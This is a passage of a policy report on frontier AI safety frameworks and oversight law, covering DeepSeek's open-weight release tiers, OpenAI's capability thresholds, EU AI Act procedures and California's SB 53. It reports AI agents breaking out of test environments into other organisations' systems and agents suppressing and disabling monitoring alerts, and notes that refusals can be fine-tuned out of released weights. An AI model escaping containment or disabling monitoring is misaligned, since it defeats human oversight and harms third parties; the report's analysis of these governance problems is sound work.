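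As METR quotes it, the EU's code requires developers to define at least one tier that the model has not reached. Tier 3 is OpenAI's highest tier in each area, so if a model reached it in any area, OpenAI would have to define a higher one there.

### DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights

DeepSeek had no framework to compare with these until the evening of 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of one. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, describes a 12-page document that commits the company to keep releasing open-weight models, but with conditions. By the next day the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that relied on copies users had saved. It is unclear whether DeepSeek considers the policy in force.

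DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four areas as OpenAI's newer scheme. According to 赵's (2026) Beijing News report, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek asks what each model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release can bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

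DeepSeek plans to test any model it might release for download with its online service's filters switched off, because a downloaded copy comes without them. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that a model could pass for online use and still be unavailable for download. DeepSeek did not name any model that it would withhold.

Switching off the filters makes the test more realistic, but someone who downloads the model can also fine-tune it to remove the refusals it was trained to give. To find out what a determined attacker could do with the model, DeepSeek would also need to test a version without those refusals.

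DeepSeek then grades the model separately in each risk area:

- L1 means that the model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can release the weights after routine evaluation.
- L2 means that the model matches or exceeds the best open-weight model but is below the world's leading models. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to a set of red lines, meaning limits on acceptable risk, and must consider releasing it in stages. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, another Chinese technology report, adds that strict safeguards and explicit approval are also required.
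- L3 means that the model matches or exceeds the world's leading models. DeepSeek can't release the weights unless the red-line analysis shows an adequate safety margin, which it must document internally.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

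These levels depend on how a model compares with its rivals, unlike OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds, so they share the weakness of the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's next model can score 70 and be at L1, which requires only routine evaluation.

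DeepSeek could reply that releasing a weaker model adds little risk because attackers would download the stronger one. This is reasonable if the two models are equally easy to get and alter. But under this rule, one careless release by any company lowers the standard for everyone who follows it. The argument also depends on the benchmark ranking models in the same order an attacker would.

The red lines are meant to set the fixed limit that the levels lack. DeepSeek defines five across the four risk areas, drawing on a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each red line describes where the model is used, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek as acknowledging that the lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international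 discussion.

An outsider would have trouble checking that judgement. DeepSeek only has to record the safety margin for an L3 model internally. A committee must approve the release of weights from L2 upwards, but its members, of whom there are at least seven, all come from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek does promise a model card with every general-purpose release, and whether the policy constrains the company will depend largely on how much of the red-line analysis that card includes.

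### From a score to a determination

OpenAI gives a fairly full account of how it gets from test results to a decision. It first runs evaluations that need few enough resources to use on every covered model. These measure proxies for the dangerous ability, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a new tier. If a model reaches that score, OpenAI looks for stronger evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model or more resource-intensive tests by outside organisations. It then makes the final decision through what it calls a "holistic judgment", which takes into account how sound the tests were.

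OpenAI, too, treats a low score as better evidence than a high one, and some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Take the imaginary Apex 2.7 from earlier, which scored 68% on a biology test whose rule-out line was 60%. Suppose that before the test its developer thought there was a 30% chance that the model could give novices significant help. Suppose also that 95% of models with that ability would score 60% or more, and that 40% of models without it would too. Bayes' rule gives the chance that Apex has the ability, now that it has scored above the line:

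(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.50

The result raised the developer's estimate from 30% to 50%, which leaves open whether Apex has the ability. If Apex had scored below 60%, the same calculation would have given about 3%, and the developer could reasonably have ruled the ability out. The table repeats the calculation for two worse tests.

| Test | Capable models above the line | Incapable models above the line | Chance of ability after a low score | Chance after a high score |
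|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, strong elicitation | 95% | 40% | 3% | 50% |
| Same test, weak elicitation | 60% | 25% | 19% | 51% |
| Saturated test | 99% | 95% | 8% | 31% |

Weak elicitation mainly makes low scores less reliable, because a model that fails a test still has a 19% chance of being dangerous. OpenAI treats the result of a one-off attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use, because better prompts and tools may appear later. METR found that nine frameworks include capability thresholds, but only seven include a stated intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. The other two are Magic's and xAI's, so a finding that one of their models was below a threshold would need especially close reading.

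A saturated test is one on which nearly every new model does well. In the example, a high score moves the estimate only from 30% to 31%, too small a change to be useful. A low score would still be informative, but hardly any model gets one. As models improve, developers lose the cheap tests that once let them say confidently that a model was below the threshold.

Developers can build harder tests, but the most informative ones for biology are threat simulations with human participants, which are slow and expensive. METR notes that Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet using trials of how much the model helped novices, a test of whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of laboratory questions. A developer that releases a new model every few months may not be able to repeat the human trials each time.

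Alternatively, a developer can treat a model as having crossed the threshold as a precaution, which OpenAI says it has done even without direct evidence that a model had the capability. This is usually the right decision when safeguards impose little burden, because leaving out a filter that was needed may help somebody make a weapon, which is worse than inconveniencing some biologists with an unnecessary one.

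Precautionary designations make it harder to tell from the record how capable a model is. An earlier OpenAI assessment described versions of its deep research system, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so readers know roughly how capable the system was. A later model with a precautionary designation might also be on the cusp, or far beyond it. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer also has less reason to pay for the expensive trial that would determine which.

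OpenAI's next threshold up, Critical, requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. Treating a model as Critical merely because nobody could rule it out would therefore be much more burdensome than treating it as High. Developers will probably look harder for evidence that a model is below such a threshold, and outsiders should examine that evidence more closely.

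### Who should set the thresholds

The law currently leaves developers mostly to set their own thresholds. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess those thresholds. Under the EU's code, signatories write their own tiers, which should be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do.

The best reason for this arrangement is that the science is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes a lack of stable scientific consensus to the speed of technical change. If a regulator fixed a rule-out score today, every model might exceed it within a year. Microsoft similarly argues that its descriptive thresholds leave room to adapt while people are still learning how to assess these risks. Developers also know things about their models and products that a regulator doesn't.

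Companies release models in different ways. DeepSeek, for instance, publishes weights and can't withdraw them later, while OpenAI can change the filters on its service overnight. These differences are a reason for different safeguards but not for different thresholds, because who sells a model doesn't affect whether it can help a novice make a weapon.

Common thresholds would allow readers to compare one company's determinations with another's, which they can't do with the present labels. They would also reduce a conflict of interest, because the same company now writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges the results and bears the consequences if the model crosses the threshold. The company can also revise the threshold. DeepSeek's policy disappeared from public view within a day.

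This matters more as governments come to rely on the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly treat them as a way to hold companies to account, and examines what they commit each company to do. It assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An aircraft manufacturer has to meet a regulator's safety standard rather than its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that new practices for managing frontier AI risk often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

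Help to novices in biology is the obvious place to begin setting a common threshold, because several developers already use nearly the same wording. They would also have to agree on who counts as a novice, whether the model must help with deploying the weapon, and which year's tools to compare it with, all of which would be fairly easy. Agreeing on the test and on the score that rules the ability out would be harder, but without that agreement, two companies could adopt identical wording and still reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models. A common threshold for loss of control would be premature, since OpenAI calls most of its own tiers for that risk exploratory. A regulator could set a minimum for biology now and let developers adopt stricter thresholds, or thresholds for other risks.

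## How does the European Union keep track?

The European Union keeps track of the most capable models mainly through documents that providers send in confidence to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Officials can therefore know much more than the public about how a company tested a model.

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later, as the Arabic news site Arab48 explained in October 2026. Under the Act, providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. This covers any of the 33 models on Epoch's June 2025 list that were on sale in the EU by 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4, so their paperwork may not be complete yet.

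### One model's path through the procedure

Suppose a start-up decides on 1 February 2027 to train a model called Larch with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will exceed that level, so the notice is due by 15 February, before there is any model to test. The table assumes that the start-up has signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of steps for complying with the Act, and has no safety framework yet.

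| Date | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The start-up commits to the training run | Nobody outside the company |
| By 15 February | It notifies the Commission, and can argue that Larch poses no systemic risk | The Commission |
| By 15 March | It confirms its safety framework, then sends a full copy within five working days | The AI Office |
| 1 September | It releases Larch and hands over a Model Report, the safety and security report on that model | The AI Office |
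| By 1 March 2028 | It updates the Model Report, if Larch is still among its most capable models | The AI Office |
| No date set | The Commission puts Larch on a public list | Everyone |

The February deadline and the public list come from Article 52 of the Act, and the other deadlines come from the code. If the start-up contests the classification, the Commission has no deadline for deciding and no duty to announce its decision, according to the European Commission's published text of Article 52. An outsider who heard nothing about Larch couldn't tell whether the start-up had won its argument, was still waiting for an answer or had never notified the Commission.

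If the start-up sends no notice, the Commission may designate Larch as soon as it learns of the model, but it would probably have to hear about it from someone else. The Act's scientific panel of 60 experts can raise an alert, and the AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on other firms' models.

### The list of models with systemic risk

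Article 52(6) obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December 2026. Its page on Article 52 links to guidelines but not to a list, and press accounts of the first enforcement actions don't mention one. This evidence is weak, because the list could be somewhere less prominent on the Commission's site.

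Confidentiality is a good reason to delay listing some models. Larch's developer notifies the Commission before training begins, so listing the model immediately would reveal the developer's plans to rivals. But the Commission could wait to name a model until it is on sale, when its name is already public.

A published list would show how many models the EU expects providers to evaluate, which Epoch can only estimate. That number is the denominator in the coverage formula. The list would not provide the numerator, because Article 52 does not require it to include test results.

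### What signatories send to the AI Office

Article 55 of the Act states these providers' duties in general terms. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), providers must evaluate their models, conduct adversarial testing (organised attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and misuse. The code of practice turns these duties into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

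Under that chapter, a company first gives the AI Office its unredacted safety framework. The framework must include the company's risk tiers, its safeguards, and a forecast of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as it explains its assumptions. For example, a company whose best model is at the second of three tiers for cyberattack might put the chance of a third-tier model at 20% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.

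These forecasts could be the most useful part of the framework, because the AI Office can use them to anticipate when a company will cross a tier. It can also check them later. If a company gave a 20% chance of crossing a tier and then crossed it within three months, officials would have some reason to doubt how well the company understood its own progress, though a single miss wouldn't prove much.

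The framework must also say who inside the company is responsible for the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this part of the code, which divides the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a determination later proves wrong, the AI Office can ask who made it, who was supposed to check it, and whether the checker had the resources to do so.

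The Model Report is closer to the kind of record described in the first section. It describes the model, the company's evaluations and safeguards, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version first, then take up to 15 more working days to send the full one, so a model can be on sale for about three weeks before the AI Office has the details of its tests.

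The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer stands. The code gives examples:

- Further training, new tools or more computation at run time have materially changed what the model can do.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different products.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
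- New findings cast doubt on whether the original tests were valid.

If the company is changing the model itself, it must finish the update before it releases the change. It must also send a new report at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip this report if, for instance, nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

These rules address much of the problem of untested updates sold under an old name. Their weak point is that the developer judges whether a change is material. A developer that ran no new tests after an update might sincerely believe the old justification still held.

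### What the public sees

Under the code, signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such summary. The full Model Reports stay with the AI Office. To learn the results of particular tests, the public still depends mostly on system cards that developers publish voluntarily or because other laws require them. Many models in the EU are therefore "evaluated" only in the weakest sense described earlier.

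The Commission publishes the names of the code's signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. In the summer of 2025, when the code was new, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A provider that refuses to sign the code still has the same legal duties. Under Article 55, a provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that the provider compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that the provider may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. A record-keeper can tell from a signature which documents should exist for a model, but not whether the tests in them were any good.

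### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, when it sent AI companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described two sets of requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

| | Safety requests | Copyright requests |
|---|---|---|
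| Recipients | Some developers of the "most advanced" models, whom the Commission did not name | More than 30 AI companies |
| Questions | Protection of models against theft, access for outside evaluators, use of outside safety advice, monitoring after release | Compliance with EU copyright rules, and summaries of training data |
| How the Commission chose them | It left out some providers with whom it had already been in close contact | They had not published the training-data form, or had not answered informal questions about copyright |

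The figure of 30 companies belongs to the copyright requests, but several later accounts applied it to the requests about safety. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese technology site, reports that more than 30 companies received requests focused on systemic risk. Arab48 wrote that the Commission was reviewing replies from over 30 companies about safety and security. Either account would lead a reader to conclude that at least 30 companies had to account for their dangerous-capability tests, but a company can have to provide a summary of its training data even if none of its models is anywhere near the systemic-risk class.

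The confusion may come partly from the letters. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes a document titled "Simple request for information", with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. He is a lawyer whose firm, Prighter, represents providers, so he is better placed than most commentators to know what they received.

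Sources also disagree about when the requests were sent. Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent them on 24 August. A law firm writes on Mondaq that the office issued them on 29 August, but this can't be right, because Euractiv had already reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent them that week. Huxiu reports that Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August, which probably explains the error. The AI Office probably sent them on 24 August, and Virkkunen probably first confirmed them publicly on 26 August.

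If a company ignores a request, the Commission would first send another, according to Euractiv, and could fine the company if that also went unanswered. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. False, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

### Answers and further questions

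In October Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies for information (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). It isn't clear from her remarks whether the Chinese companies received the safety questions, the copyright questions or both.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had answered the safety requests by November and the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents that summer in which their models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe.

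Officials said in July that both companies had told the Commission about the first incidents before the news became public, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Virkkunen said in November that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a serious weakness in a system built on self-reporting, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The AI Office also relies on these companies for its account of their dangerous-capability tests.

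Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission asked about the incidents in October, a month earlier than Virkkunen said. Her date is safer to rely on, though the Commission may have written more than once. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, from a small French technology site, mentions two requests to each company and replies on 24 November. The Commission officially confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had announced no finding that either company broke the law.

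### Testing a model directly

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. The AI Office can use this power if a company's answers to information requests under Article 91 aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying. It can also use it to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model through the interface that customers use or more directly, including to its source code. Depending on the result, it can order the company to fix a problem or to restrict the model's availability in the EU.

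Before August 2026, officials could only ask for access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about its Mythos model. Anthropic authorised the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use Mythos in early June. A month later the agency had still not tested it, because the Commission and the company were negotiating the terms, according to EFE's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas*. In the meantime, the US government had banned Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the model and then lifted the ban.

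Article 92 deals better with an unwilling company than with an unwilling government. If the US government imposed such a ban again, the Commission could fine the company or keep the model off the European market, but it would still have no test result.

The AI Office also needs people who can run the tests. It was adding 38 staff when enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), but their work ranges from deepfakes to cyber threats. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the Commission plans an EU evaluation mechanism for 2027.

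The AI Office is also considering whether outsiders could work inside the companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 2026, announces a January workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get long-term, employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents. Participants will discuss whether that access should extend to models the company uses only internally, what the evaluators could publish, and on what grounds a provider could delay or redact their findings. Article 92 itself doesn't oblige the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, so the public record might not include even tests the regulator runs directly.

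### Models that never leave the company

According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face break-in. This raises the legal question of whether the AI Act applies to a model that a company uses but never releases, which Andrš (2026) examines in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

Those who think it doesn't apply rely on the Act's definitions, as the Huxiu commentary sets out. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this argument, a company that never does so isn't a provider and has no duty to evaluate the model, report incidents or protect the weights.

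Virkkunen replied that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Another Commission official gave a narrower answer to Euronews, whose *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* drew wider attention to the dispute in October. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

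The official's argument is weak on its own. Companies place products on a market by supplying them, and a model that breaks into another company's servers has not been supplied to anyone. A duty that begins when a model escapes also comes too late to make the developer assess the risk of an escape. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points to a more promising argument, which is that the Act's exemption for research and testing before release does not cover tests under real-world conditions. An agent that has escaped onto the open internet is arguably operating in such conditions, even though its developer never meant it to.

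Several other parts of the Act also count against a blanket exemption:

- Timing. Larch's developer must notify the Commission before it has trained the model, so at least one duty comes well before release.
- Risks from development. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the summer's incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.
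- Shared origins. Under the Commission's guidelines, an internal version built on the same large pre-training run as a product already on sale counts as the same model, and so is already on the market.

Recital 97 of the Act partly supports each side. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights aren't affected. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But it repeats the exclusion for research before release, and recitals only guide the interpretation of a law.

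The claim that internal models escape the Act altogether is therefore too broad. It is wrong for a model that the company later sells, and probably for one that shares its pre-training with a product on sale. It is most plausible for a model that a company trains from scratch, uses only for its own research and never intends to release, though no court has yet ruled on such a case. A company could use such a model for months, perhaps to help build its successors, and the AI Office might have no detailed account of its dangerous capabilities, because the code requires a Model Report only when a model goes on the market.

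## What do other governments require developers to report?

Outsiders see little of what companies send to the EU's AI Office, and developers may not file any report on a model they never release. California's SB 53 partly addresses both gaps by requiring the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and to tell the state confidentially about the risks of models they use internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but as of early December 2026 only California's was in force.

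### What California's law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A State Assembly committee called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the state ways to verify their claims.

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are over both the compute and revenue thresholds described earlier. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. According to the text in AGORA's archive, these include how the developer sets and assesses its own thresholds, which safeguards it applies based on the results, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must follow its framework. It can change the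 framework at any time, including to remove a commitment, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

For anyone tracking evaluations, the most useful document is the transparency report. A large developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its framework
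- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps the developer took to meet its framework.

Developers began publishing system cards voluntarily, but a system card that contains this information now counts as the report the law requires for these models. If a large developer releases a model above the compute threshold and publishes no results, a record-keeper can note both the missing results and a possible breach of California law.

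The law requires only summaries, though. A developer doesn't have to publish scores, the number of attempts or the exact version tested, so a lawful report could fall far short of the 28 criteria in the STREAM standard. The developer can also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

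The law also lets developers define, in their own frameworks, when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Google's release of an updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models, on 12 February 2026 illustrates the problem. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, as Gallagher writes for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Google replied that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests.

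A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, people used the model for seven days before Google published an evaluation. This is plausible but unproven, because a mode that reasons for longer can score much higher without a new underlying model. Outsiders can't determine whether Gallagher is right, and neither SB 53 nor Google's framework makes anyone outside the company responsible for finding out.

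### Internal models and incidents

A developer doesn't have to produce a transparency report for a model that it uses only internally or shares with others mainly for testing. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The office must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

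California officials may therefore learn about a risky internal model well before the AI Office would receive a Model Report on it. But developers only have to summarise whatever assessments exist, so a developer that does few assessments will have little to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's risk process covers models deployed externally "and in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. It does not specify which internal deployments are covered.

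Developers of any size with a model over the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed
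- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a poor match for the incidents on this list. Nobody was hurt, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Only the fourth kind of incident could apply, but OpenAI would have to concede that its models had deceived it, and it could argue that the behaviour arose in a test of hacking ability. A closer match is OpenAI's October report that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

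In August, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The change would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. What happened at Hugging Face fits that description, and the request suggests that OpenAI doesn't think the current text clearly covers such conduct.

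Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed an incident report for any of these events, because the reports are also exempt from the public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, but the information in it will be anonymised and aggregated.

The law gives the state one source of information independent of the company's own account, which is the employees responsible for managing these risks. A developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

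A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas fines in the EU can reach 3% of turnover or €15 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law but owe nothing under that clause.

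### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and its complaints are the best public tests so far of what the law can do.

The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that a High rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

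OpenAI answered that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts.

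Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

On the published facts, the Midas Project has a better case than OpenAI. Even if OpenAI's reading of the wording is right, its defence has a second weakness. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having a dangerous capability when it couldn't rule that out. If it had done so here, the safeguards would have been required on either reading.

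SB 53 excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for a developer that breaks its own framework. The law might therefore not protect OpenAI even if the company honestly misread its framework, although a court might give some weight to what the company says it meant. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by changing the wording before the release and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

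The same dispute would probably not arise today under SB 53, California's law. Since May, OpenAI's framework under that law has been the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards, but the framework doesn't include the specific rule about High cyber capability that caused the dispute. The Preparedness Framework still exists, but breaching it no longer clearly breaks the law unless OpenAI also misleads people about it.

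Gallagher reports that Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and Anthropic's more detailed promises remained in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher is a critic of these companies, but a company has an obvious reason to promise less in a document it can be penalized for violating.

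### The missing risk tiers

The second complaint was about the new document. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 14 September that the Midas Project had found no risk tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, all released since May. OpenAI had published results under the Preparedness Framework instead. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements.

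The omission matters more in some risk areas than in others. For biological and chemical weapons, a reader can work out the tier from a High or Critical rating. The same is largely true for cyberattacks at the top of the scale, where both schemes describe a model that can carry out advanced attacks by itself. Forlini counts harmful manipulation among the areas with missing tiers, but OpenAI had none to assign because it has not set tiers for that area.

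The Preparedness Framework covers only part of loss of control, however, so readers of the three system cards can't work out where OpenAI would have placed the models for that risk. The first card came out in June, a few weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's best defence is that it promised to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But in the same document, it writes that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each risk area before accepting the remaining risk. If OpenAI did this for Astra, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results. If it didn't, it departed from its framework, unless that qualifier excuses it.

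Part of the trouble may be that OpenAI uses one report for two laws. It says that its transparency report under SB 53 is the same document as its Model Report under the EU's code of practice, and that it "also" publishes details in system cards. The EU lets a company keep the Model Report confidential, but California requires the company to publish the transparency report on its website. If the tiers appear only in a document held by the EU's AI Office, OpenAI hasn't met California's requirement.

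This complaint is the easier of the two to verify, because anyone can search a system card for a tier. OpenAI could also fix this breach more easily, by adding a few lines to each card.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the first complaint, and there seems to have been no public action on either complaint since. The state has instead sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

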